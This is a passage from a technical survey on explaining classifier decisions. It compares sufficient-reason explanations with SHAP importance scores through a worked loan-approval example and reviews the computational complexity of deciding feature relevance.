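Another way to save time is to analyse a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the original network with a reduced one, built so that any set of features sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. A set that is minimal for the reduced network may not be minimal for the original, so the method gradually enlarges the reduced network as the explanation shrinks.

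Scaling was still a problem in autumn 2026. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the program VeriX failed on most image-classification tasks when the networks had 200 neurons per hidden layer, though it did well on medical data. The paper's own method produces logical formulas instead of lists of features, and a single explanation can be tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

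### Replacing the other features with a baseline

Another test, which takes much less computation, gives every feature outside S one chosen value and runs the model once. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call S a baseline sufficient reason if the prediction does not change. The baseline might be black for images and, for text, the special mask token that replaces hidden words when language models such as BERT are trained.

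Which sets are sufficient depends on the baseline. If the baseline sets all the loan features to 0, {G} is the only minimal sufficient set for Ana. If the baseline is an applicant who owns a home but has neither a high income nor a guarantor, {I} is also sufficient, because Ana's high income is combined with the baseline's home. This baseline also breaks monotonicity, since adding Ana's lack of a home to {I} leads to a refusal. If the baseline has a guarantor, every set is sufficient, including the empty one.

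Replacing features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, we may learn little about how a model classifies whole images from its output on a half-blank one.

### Networks trained to give their own reasons

Bassan and colleagues address both this problem and the cost of searching by changing how the network learns. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives a network two outputs, the usual prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with numbers of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input a second time, with these features kept and the others altered. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

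- the error of the original prediction;
- the error in reproducing that prediction from the altered input;
- the total of the numbers given to the features, which keeps the explanation short.

The alteration can insert a baseline, draw random values, or apply an adversarial attack, which searches within a radius for changes that would alter the prediction. With attacks of radius 0.12, they compared SST with Anchors and SIS, two programs that search for sufficient sets after training. Each cell gives the average share of the image in the explanation, then the share of explanations that remained sufficient under attack:

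| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.15%, 77.3% |
| SST | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.46%, 80.9% |

SST produced an explanation in well under a thousandth of a second, while SIS took over four minutes per image on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST but fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

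On MNIST, 1.4% of the image is about 11 pixels, a tenth of FAME's best result and at a larger radius. But the two figures are not comparable, because FAME proves that no exception exists within its radius, whereas an attack can miss one. On ImageNet, the attack found exceptions to about a fifth of SST's explanations. Training against attacks also tends to make a network more robust, and a robust network needs fewer fixed pixels, so SST's explanations may be short partly because the training changed the network.

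Explanations of text were longer. On film reviews, SST kept 29% of the words when it replaced the rest with the mask token, and 98% of these explanations preserved the prediction. When it used random words instead of the mask token, it kept about half the words, and 96% of the explanations preserved the prediction. Anchors kept only about 1% of the words, but fewer than 40% of its explanations preserved the prediction when the other words were masked.

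SST doubles the computation needed for training, and more than doubles it if it uses attacks. It also cannot explain a model that is already in use. A bank that wanted such explanations would have to train a new network, and the explanations would describe the new network's decisions, not the ones the bank had already made.

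## Why importance scores disagree with irrelevance

Fixing Ana's high income raises the probability of her approval from 0.625 to 0.75, although her income is irrelevant to the decision. The most widely used importance scores add up changes of this kind, so an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score.

### Shapley values and SHAP scores

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose that each group S of players could earn an amount v(S) on its own. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the total on arrival. A player's Shapley value is this credit averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For *m* players,

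Sv(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S without player i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

To explain a decision, we treat the features as the players. The amount v(S) is the classifier's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary at random. People often call the resulting numbers SHAP scores, after a program that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to estimate them.

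If 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal, v(S) is the probability of approval. Suppose again that a fair coin toss sets each feature outside S. Phone type and form colour never change Ana's probability, so they score 0, and the other three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to G | Credit to I | Credit to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, I, H | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| G, H, I | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
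| I, G, H | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| I, H, G | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| H, G, I | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| H, I, G | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Average (the score) | 5/12 | 1/24 | −1/12 |

The scores add up to 0.375, the difference between Ana's output of 1 and the overall average of 0.625. Income and home ownership are both irrelevant to her approval, but neither has a score of 0. Fixing either one raises or lowers the average only if it is fixed before the guarantor, because until then the average includes applicants without one. Once G = 1 is fixed, approval is certain, so fixing another feature doesn't change the average.

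### Which applicants the score compares Ana with

Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game* (2019), show another way to reach such scores. Pick some other applicant as a reference, and let v(S) be the decision on a composite applicant with Ana's values on S and the reference's values elsewhere. Each reference gives its own set of scores, and the average over all references is the SHAP score. For Ana, the references fall into four groups:

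| Reference applicant | Share of references | G | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a guarantor | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no guarantor, no home | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no guarantor, a home, low income | 1/8 | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| no guarantor, a home, high income | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average | | 5/12 | 1/24 | −1/12 |

The importance score for Ana's income comes entirely from the third group. If a home owner with a low income and no guarantor had Ana's income instead, the bank would approve the loan. This fact is about someone unlike Ana, who has a guarantor and does not own a home.

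Ben's scores are 5/24 for his guarantor and 1/12 each for his income and home ownership. Home ownership is irrelevant to Ana's approval but relevant to Ben's, yet its scores are the same size, −1/12 for Ana and 1/12 for Ben. No cut-off on the size of the score could therefore separate the two cases.

### Null players

Shapley's rule assigns 0 to a null player, which is a player who never changes the total by joining, regardless of who joined earlier. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature with no effect on the function scores 0 against every reference. They call such a feature "irrelevant", which is a much stronger condition than being irrelevant to one decision. Phone type meets this condition, but Ana's income does not, because it changes the outcome for some of the composite applicants.

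Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who advocated Shapley values for explaining classifiers in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true, at least when the features are independent, if "no influence" means that the feature never affects the function. But the wording mentions one prediction, which suggests that "no influence" means the feature is irrelevant to that prediction. Ana's income is a counterexample to the claim in that sense.

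A score of 0 doesn't prove that a feature is a null player either. Take the classifier (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) when all three features are 1. Z belongs to the sufficient reason {X, Z}, yet it scores 0:

- If Z arrives when only X is fixed, the average output rises from 0.75 to 1, because X now decides the output and X is 1.
- If Z arrives when only Y is fixed, the average falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because Y no longer counts.
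- In every other case it stays the same.

The rise and the fall happen equally often and cancel out. Huang and Marques-Silva use the same function, with the variables renamed, to show that a relevant feature can have a score of 0.

### Conditional and interventional scores

There are two sensible ways to let the features outside S vary when features are correlated, and they are equivalent when features are independent. The conditional version averages the output over the applicants who share the instance's values on S. The interventional version fixes the features in S at the instance's values but draws the others from the whole population, which removes any correlation between the features in S and the rest.

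Suppose, as in the earlier example, that blue forms go to exactly the applicants with a guarantor, while the other features remain independent. The two versions then give Ana different scores:

| Version | G | C | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 5/12 | 0 | 1/24 | −1/12 |
| Conditional | 19/96 | 19/96 | 1/32 | −5/96 |

In the conditional version, knowing that the form is blue makes approval certain, so whichever of G and C is added first gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, each gets half. In the interventional version, the guarantor is still drawn from its original distribution when the form's colour is fixed. Colour alone never changes the model's output, so it gets no credit.

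Three papers from 2020 differ on which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional one. They argue that explaining a model means asking what it would output if one set its inputs to certain values, a causal question that does not depend on correlations between the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that conditional scores can credit a feature the model does not use, and they recommend comparing the instance with a single baseline input. Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional scores suit an applicant who wants to know how the bank's model will respond to a change, while conditional scores suit a biologist who uses a model to learn which genes are associated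 with a disease.

The loan example supports the view that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. If the question is whether the bank's model uses the colour of the form, only the interventional answer is right. Under the second bank's rule, C ∨ (I ∧ H), Ana would get the same conditional scores, but her interventional scores would be 5/12 for colour and 0 for the guarantor. However, the interventional version runs both models on applicants who cannot exist. The conditional version considers only possible applicants, so, like a constrained sufficient reason, it can give weight to a feature that the model ignores.

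The scores disagree with relevance in both versions, because Ana's income and home ownership are irrelevant but have nonzero scores. Using a single baseline does not fix this. If the baseline applicant has a guarantor, the classifier approves every composite and all of Ana's scores are 0, including the score for her guarantor, which is necessary.

### The counterexamples

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how often scores and relevance disagree by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For each function and each of its 16 inputs, they used the truth table to compute the exact scores (with all inputs equally likely) and find the relevant features. The first column of figures below gives the share of functions with at least one decision of the kind described. The second gives the number of reported cases divided by the 1,048,544 decisions, which is an upper limit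 on the share of decisions affected.

| Disagreement | Functions | Decisions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 while an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

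Features are ranked here by the absolute value of their scores. The figures for functions are high partly because a function is counted if a problem occurs in just one of its 16 decisions. Enumeration also gives every function equal weight, and most functions of four features look random and are unlike anything a bank would use. The loan classifier has the first problem for 24 of its 32 applicants, but an irrelevant feature never ranks above a relevant one.

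Ana's case is one of the published counterexamples. Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the first problem with the function x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) at the input (0, 0, 1). If the variables stand for "no guarantor", "low income" and "no home", the function is the bank's rule for refusals and the input describes Ana. The reported scores are −0.417, −0.042 and 0.083, the same as hers with the signs reversed.

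The last row of the table shows the most striking disagreement. The classifier, described earlier, returns 1 only if the first of its four features is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1, so it returns 0 when all four are 0. For that input, the first feature is irrelevant and the other three are necessary, but the first scores 0.172 and the others −0.120 each. Fixing the first feature at 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, because the classifier never returns 1 when that feature is 1.

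One possible defence of the scores is that positive and negative ones should not be compared by size, because a positive score means that the feature pushed towards 1, against the actual output. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the first feature plays no role in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. They also found that in 11.7% of functions an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

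Enumeration is impractical beyond a few features, so Huang and Marques-Silva proved that each kind of disagreement also occurs in larger functions. For example, they construct a relevant feature with a score of 0 by taking two copies of any non-constant function, each with its own variables, and adding a feature that selects which copy determines the output. When both copies receive the same values and return 1, the selector is relevant, but its effects cancel as Z's did above.

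The proofs show that such functions exist, but not that they are common. With nine features, this construction guarantees at least 65,534 functions with the problem, out of 2⁵¹² in total. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper in 2023, and the reviews are public. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of the paper with the enumeration.

### Numbered classes and published models

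*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to classifiers with more than two classes. Its smallest example has two yes/no features and returns class 3 whenever the first is 1. When the first is 0, it returns class 0 or class 4, depending on the second. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees class 3, so the second is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

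This example averages class numbers as if they were quantities, which weakens it. If classes 0, 3 and 4 were "refuse", "approve" and "refer to a manager", an average of 2.5 would mean nothing. We can avoid the problem by scoring a yes/no output instead, such as whether the class is 3. That output depends only on the first feature, so the first scores 0.5 and the second, now a null player, scores 0. With the same change, the paper's other constructed examples with several classes also stop being counterexamples. The yes/no counterexamples remain, because their output already has this form.

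Huang and Marques-Silva got more telling results from models that other people had published. They looked for decisions in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, they found 151 such decisions among the 768 possible inputs (19.7%). In a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, they found 82 among 486 (about 17%). They also built decision diagrams from five public datasets, and between 11.5% and 33.3% of the instances tested had an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one. The percentages for the two trees count every combination of values equally, so the share of real patients affected could be higher or lower.

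For one patient in the meningitis tree, the decision has two sufficient reasons: age with zone of residence, and age with the absence of vomiting. Zone and vomiting each score 0.045. The absence of petechiae, small spots on the skin, is irrelevant but scores −0.143, about three times as large in magnitude. In this tree, the presence of petechiae alone is enough for the same decision, so their absence, like Ana's lack of a home, removed an additional route to an outcome that the patient reached anyway.

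### Misleading scores or a different question?

In the same paper, Huang and Marques-Silva respond to comments on their earlier work. The main objection they report is that scores and relevance may be different measures of importance, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. They reply that a feature can be all-important for a prediction and score 0, while a feature that helps neither to guarantee the prediction nor to change it gets the highest score. They see no way to interpret the scores that would stop them from misleading people. They concede that advocates of the scores used words like "influence" without defining them, but argue that the results disprove those advocates' claims on any ordinary reading.

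The scores still have an exact meaning despite these counterexamples. Ana's 1/24 for income is the effect of giving her income to other applicants, averaged over all the cases in the formula. In the four-feature classifier, the top-ranked irrelevant feature affects how easily the output could change, which an auditor might well want to know.

Cases like Ana's do show that a common way of using importance scores is mistaken. The bank would approve her loan whether or not she owned a home. But if it tells her that her lack of a home counted against her, with a score of −1/12, she may conclude that buying one would improve her position. A home would only protect her against losing her guarantor, and the score does not distinguish that protection from a change in the decision. The argument that an irrelevant feature is absolutely unimportant needs a premise about what counts as important, but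 someone who asks only what settled Ana's approval has already accepted that premise.

Huang and Marques-Silva also appeal to adversarial examples. They prove that if one changes as few features as possible to alter a prediction, the changed features are always relevant. This adds little independent support, because such a minimal set of changes is a contrastive explanation, and relevance can already be defined in terms of contrastive explanations.

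The scores discussed so far are exact, but the SHAP program estimates them. Marques-Silva and Huang cite experiments in which its estimates had little or no correlation with the exact scores. SHAP users may therefore face estimation error in addition to the disagreement with relevance.

### Scores built from sufficient reasons

Marques-Silva and Huang suspected that the problem lay in the groups of features that Shapley's formula considers. Any group of players may form in a game, but perhaps some sets of features should not count towards an explanation. Later work kept all the groups and changed the characteristic function, v(S), instead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already defined a suitable replacement. The usual v(S) measures how often the decision stays the same. The replacement equals 1 if the decision always stays the same, which makes S sufficient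 for it, and 0 otherwise.

With this replacement, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Because sufficiency is monotone, every change in the formula is 0 or 1, so changes cannot cancel out. A feature therefore scores 0 only if it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, which is true of exactly the features that occur in no sufficient reason. For Ana, the guarantor scores 1 and every other feature scores 0. For Ben, the guarantor scores 2/3, and income and home ownership score 1/6 each.

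The Shapley–Shubik index gives these same numbers for voting power in a committee that can pass a motion with G's vote alone or with the votes of both I and H. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) takes this approach and proposes changes to the SHAP program. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) also bases its scores on sufficiency. Létoffé and colleagues require that a corrected score be 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant, that it not depend on the numbers that stand for the classes, and that the method work when the classes are not numbers. The last two conditions rule out the averaging of class numbers described above.

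A simpler score is formal feature attribution, which Izza and colleagues define as the share of a decision's sufficient reasons that contain the feature. It matches the earlier categories exactly, since it is 1 for a necessary feature, 0 for an irrelevant one and something in between for the rest. Voting theory has a closely related measure, the Holler–Packel index. Another, the Deegan–Packel index, gives each reason an equal weight and divides that weight equally among its members. All of these give Ana's guarantor 1 and her other features 0, but they differ for Ben:

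| Score for Ben | G | I | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies formal feature attribution to finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. The features are the positions in the word. One of the paper's automata rejects the word "accc", and this decision has two sufficient reasons: the first and second letters, and the first and fourth. The first position is in both reasons, so it scores 1. The second and fourth are in one each and score 1/2, and the third is in neither and scores 0. If the first letter were a "b", the automaton would accept the word.

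Cuartas Granada and colleagues call formal feature attribution "unbiased". It avoids the arbitrariness of showing one reason out of many, but counting reasons is also a choice. It gives Ben's guarantor, which is enough alone, the same score as his income, which is useless without a home. The problem is clearer in the earlier classifier with 1,000 features, where the first feature is almost always enough but every sufficient reason adds 250 of the others. Formal feature attribution gives each of the other 999 features a score of about 0.25, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives each of them about 0.00025 and the first feature 0.75.

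A score based on sufficiency agrees with relevance, but it is never negative, so Ana would not learn from it that home owners do better at this bank. The agreement also doesn't show that such a score is better in other respects, since its designers chose v(S) to produce that agreement.

### Counting the decisions that a feature can change

SHAP users often average the size of a feature's scores over many instances to judge its importance to the model as a whole. Capdevielle and Cifuentes propose the usefulness score for the same purpose. It is the number of inputs on which the feature is necessary. In the loan example, the score is 24 for the guarantor, 8 each for income and home ownership, and 0 for phone type and form colour. This score does not conflict with relevance because, by their theorem on useful features, it is 0 only for features that are irrelevant to every decision.

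They compared the score with SHAP on three public datasets, which cover house prices in California, demand for shared bicycles, and the incomes of adults in census records. They divided each numerical feature into six ranges, trained 20 decision trees per dataset and ranked the features by both methods. The table gives the average number of features that the two rankings had in common among their first one, three, five and seven:

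| Features compared | House prices | Bicycle demand | Adult incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| first 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.85 |
| first 5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| first 7 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.25 |

SHAP and the usefulness score agree substantially on the top features. The last row is weaker evidence of agreement, at least for the housing data, because any two rankings of only eight features share at least six of their first seven. For adult income, SHAP always ranked relationship first, while the usefulness score ranked capital gain first. Capdevielle and Cifuentes favour capital gain, based on earlier analyses of the data.

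The two methods may disagree because they weight inputs differently. The usefulness score counts every combination of values once, while Capdevielle and Cifuentes averaged the SHAP values over the people in the training data. Most people report no capital gain, so a model can respond strongly to large gains that few of them have. The usefulness score then describes the function correctly, but it is a poor measure of how many people's decisions depend on the feature.

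### Features that change only the confidence

Many classifiers compute a number and compare it with a threshold. A feature that is irrelevant to the class can still change the number. The loan perceptron approves if 2G + I + H ≥ 2, and Ana's total is 3. With a low income it would be 2, which is still enough. Suppose the bank converts totals into confidence with the usual S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−(total − 1.5)). Ana's high income raises the model's confidence in her approval from 62% to 82%, even though it has no bearing on the approval.

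Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, study this effect in boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. In their example, two trees classify an iris as *setosa* if the total is negative. For one flower, petal width alone guarantees this class. Petal length is not part of that explanation, but it determines whether the total is −5 (99.3% confidence) or −3 (95.3% confidence).

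They define an explanation's minimum confidence threshold as the total closest to the class boundary among inputs that match the explanation. For the flower this is −3, and for Ana's reason {G} it is 2, the total of an applicant with a guarantor, a low income and no home. A confidence-aware explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees a chosen total as well as the class. If the bank requires a total of at least 3, {G} is no longer sufficient, and Ana's only reason is {G, I}. The bank cannot require more than 3, because Ana's own total is 3 and she matches every explanation of her case.

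Adding features to a set never weakens this guarantee, so the deletion algorithm still works. At each step, a solver finds the worst total possible given the remaining features, instead of checking only whether the class could change. In experiments with boosted trees, Chagas and colleagues found that ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model's confidence on the instance. Confidence-aware explanations guaranteed more and were only slightly longer.

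Part of the dispute over scores therefore depends on which output one explains. When SHAP is applied to the perceptron's total, with independent fair features, it gives Ana's guarantor a score of 1, her income 1/2 and her lack of a home −1/2. Her income did raise the total, and it belongs to the reason {G, I}, which guarantees a total of at least 3. The scores still disagree with this reason about home ownership, which scores as high as income in magnitude although {G, I} guarantees that total without it.

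## How hard it is to show that a feature is irrelevant

A score built from sufficiency is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so computing such a score is at least as hard as deciding relevance. A program can decide relevance for any decision tree of ordinary size, but there is no practical method for a large neural network. Necessity and usefulness are usually easier to decide.

### Four complexity classes

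Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions by how the computing time needed to answer them grows with the size of the input, which here is the model and the instance together.

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, so that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
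- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, but checking it is itself a question in coNP (the class Σ₂ᴾ), and the same questions with "yes" and "no" exchanged (Π₂ᴾ).

A question is hard for a class if every question in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe these classes differ. If they do, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer every case of a question that is complete for NP, coNP or the second level, though many cases may still be easy.

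### What each question requires

All three questions rely on sufficiency checks. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is in coNP, because one counterexample proves that the set is not sufficient. For decision trees, the check takes polynomial time. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that the check is coNP-complete for random forests, even though each tree is easy to check separately.

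Testing whether a feature is necessary takes only one such check, which requires just a few runs of the model if the feature has few values. In a tree, this also works for numerical features, because the tree's thresholds divide the values into intervals and testing one value from each is enough.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes also find all the necessary features of a decision in a single pass through a tree. The program follows the instance's path and, at each test, checks where the instance would have ended up on the other branch. At Ana's test for a guarantor, the other branch leads to "refuse", so her guarantor is necessary. For Ben, every other branch leads to "approve".

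A feature is useful if it has a witness pair, two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. Anyone can check such a pair by running the classifier on both inputs, so deciding whether a feature is useful is in NP, and deciding whether it has no effect is in coNP. Capdevielle and Cifuentes place usefulness in coNP, but the certificate they describe is this same pair, which proves that a feature is useful. Their result for rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), such as G ∨ (I ∧ H), should therefore read "NP-complete".

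They also show that testing whether a feature is useful is closely related to testing whether two models are equivalent. To compare two models, one can add a feature that selects between them and test whether that feature is useful. Phone type is such a feature in the loan tree, where it selects between two identical subtrees. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that testing whether two trees are equivalent takes polynomial time.

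A feature is irrelevant if no sufficient reason contains it. To show that a feature is relevant, it is enough to find a set S that is sufficient with the feature but not without it. Checking S takes two sufficiency checks. If these take polynomial time, relevance is in NP and irrelevance is in coNP. If they are coNP-complete, relevance can rise to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that this happens for several families of classifiers.

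The table gives the known results for yes/no features. A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can rejoin. In a free diagram, no path tests a feature twice, and in an ordered diagram all paths also test the features in the same order.

| Model | Sufficiency of a set | Necessity | Relevance | Usefulness | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | P | P | P | P | Capdevielle and Cifuentes |
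| Ordered diagram | P | P | in NP, otherwise open | P | Capdevielle and Cifuentes |
| Free diagram | P | P | NP-complete | disputed | Huang and colleagues; Bassan and colleagues |
| Perceptron | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues |
| Monotone classifier | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | Huang and colleagues |
| DNF rule | coNP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete | Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva; Capdevielle and Cifuentes |
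| Random forest | coNP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete | Audemard and colleagues |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues |

The last two entries for random forests follow from those for DNF rules, because any DNF rule can be converted into an equivalent forest in linear time, as Audemard and colleagues prove.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes listed relevance for ordered diagrams as an open problem in July 2025, and it appears to remain open. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which relevance is one fixed query. A program can answer any fixed query in this language with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver if sufficiency checks take polynomial time. This result covers ordered diagrams, but it leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm for relevance exists for them.

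Two papers disagree about whether usefulness can be checked in polynomial time for free diagrams. Bassan and colleagues state that it can, by going through pairs of leaves. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call the question open, because a polynomial-time algorithm for usefulness could also decide whether two free diagrams are equivalent. Going through pairs of leaves works for a tree, where only one path ends at each leaf. In a diagram, exponentially many paths can end at the same leaf, so it is safer to treat the question as open.

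Showing that a feature is irrelevant to one of a neural network's decisions is harder than showing that it is irrelevant to all of them. A witness pair refutes the global claim, and checking the pair takes two runs of the network. Refuting the claim about one decision requires a set S, and even checking that S is sufficient is coNP-complete.

### The algorithm for decision trees

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) introduced definitions of necessary and relevant features for trees, along with a fast algorithm for finding the relevant ones. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended the algorithm to numerical features. It has four steps:

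1. Take every path that ends in a different class from the applicant's.
2. For each path, list the features on which the applicant fails the path's tests. In logical terms, the list is a clause, an "or" of conditions of which at least one must hold to keep the applicant off the path.
3. Drop every list that contains another list.
4. The features on the remaining lists are the relevant ones.

For Ben, the four paths to "refuse" give these lists:

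| Path to "refuse" | Ben's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P = 1, I = 0, G = 0 | {I, G} | keep |
| P = 1, I = 1, G = 0, H = 0 | {G, H} | keep |
| P = 0, I = 0, G = 0 | {P, I, G} | drop, contains {I, G} |
| P = 0, I = 1, G = 0, H = 0 | {P, G, H} | drop, contains {G, H} |

Income, guarantor and home ownership remain, so these are Ben's relevant features. Ana doesn't own a home, so the second path gives her the list {G}. Every other list contains G, so only her guarantor remains as a relevant feature.

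The algorithm works because the remaining lists are the applicant's contrastive explanations, which by the hitting-set duality together contain exactly the relevant features. For any feature *t* on a list, *t* and all the features outside the list form a certificate for *t*. For Ben's income and the list {I, G}, this certificate is {I, H, P, C}, and deleting surplus features from it leaves {I, H}.

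Comparing every pair of lists takes O(*m*|T|²) time for *m* features and a tree with |T| nodes. For 50 features and 1,000 nodes, this is on the order of 50 million steps.

Slightly different questions are much harder, even for trees. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some sufficient reason contains all the features in a given group. Counting the sufficient reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the certificates for any question in NP. Formal feature attribution scores a feature by dividing this count by the total number of sufficient reasons. For a tree, it is therefore easy to tell whether the score is 0, but the count may be infeasible to compute.

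### Why monotone classifiers are hard

In a monotone classifier, such as the loan rule, raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient therefore takes only two runs of the model, one with all the other features at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every combination of values in between.

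Finding one sufficient reason is therefore easy, but Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard. They start from the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true. Given a formula Φ in CNF with variables x₁ to x*ₖ*, they build a classifier with two features for each variable, *pᵢ* for "x*ᵢ* is true" and *nᵢ* for "x*ᵢ* is false", and one more feature, *t*. Let Φ′ be the formula Φ with *pᵢ* in place of x*ᵢ* and *nᵢ* in place of ¬x*ᵢ*. The classifier returns 1 if

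(*p*₁ ∧ *n*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*pₖ* ∧ *nₖ*) ∨ (*t* ∧ Φ′).

This formula contains no negations, so the classifier is monotone. On the instance where every feature is 1, *t* is relevant exactly when Φ is satisfiable:

- Suppose some choice of truth values satisfies Φ. Fix *t* and, for each variable, whichever of *pᵢ* and *nᵢ* matches that choice. Φ′ is then true, so the set is sufficient. Without *t* it is not, because the output is 0 when all the free features are 0.
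- Suppose *t* is relevant. Every relevant feature is useful, so *t* changes the output on some input. On that input Φ′ is true and no pair *pᵢ*, *nᵢ* has both values equal to 1. Making x*ᵢ* true exactly when *pᵢ* = 1 then satisfies Φ.

For example, (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x is true when x is false and y is true, so *t* belongs to a sufficient reason with "x is false" and "y is true". Adding the condition ¬y makes the formula unsatisfiable, so *t* has no effect on the classifier. The construction therefore proves that usefulness is NP-hard for monotone classifiers too.

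### Linear models and graph networks

Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete even for a scorecard that adds up points. Suppose an applicant has four features, worth 6, 10, 14 and 1 points, and the bank requires 21. The one-point feature is relevant because 6 + 14 + 1 is exactly 21. If the bank required 19 points, the one-point feature would be relevant only if some of the others added up to 18, and none do. With 60 other features, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations to consider.

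The difficulty depends on the weights having many digits. If 60 features are each worth a whole number of points up to 100, their total cannot exceed 6,000, and a program can tabulate which totals are possible. Weights learned from data are rarely small whole numbers.

The shortest sufficient reason, by contrast, is easy to find for a linear model, because one can add features in order of how much they contribute. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, extend this method to linear models that abstain when the total contribution falls between two thresholds. When the model decides, finding a shortest reason takes little more time than sorting the features. When it abstains, the reason must keep the total between the thresholds, so they use integer programming to find it, which was still fast in their experiments on ten datasets.

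Decision trees show the opposite pattern. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a tree's shortest reason is NP-complete, while deciding whether a feature is relevant is in P. A method that quickly finds short explanations may therefore not help show that a feature is irrelevant.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, find sufficient reasons for a simple kind of graph network. Such a network might classify a scientific paper by its own words and those of the papers linked to it by citations. The scores are linear in these words, so a program can find the worst case by setting each free word to whichever value counts most against the predicted class. The deletion algorithm then takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of words present, and it returns one reason. Deciding whether a particular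 word occurs in any reason is the scorecard problem again.

### Guessing sets and learning from failures

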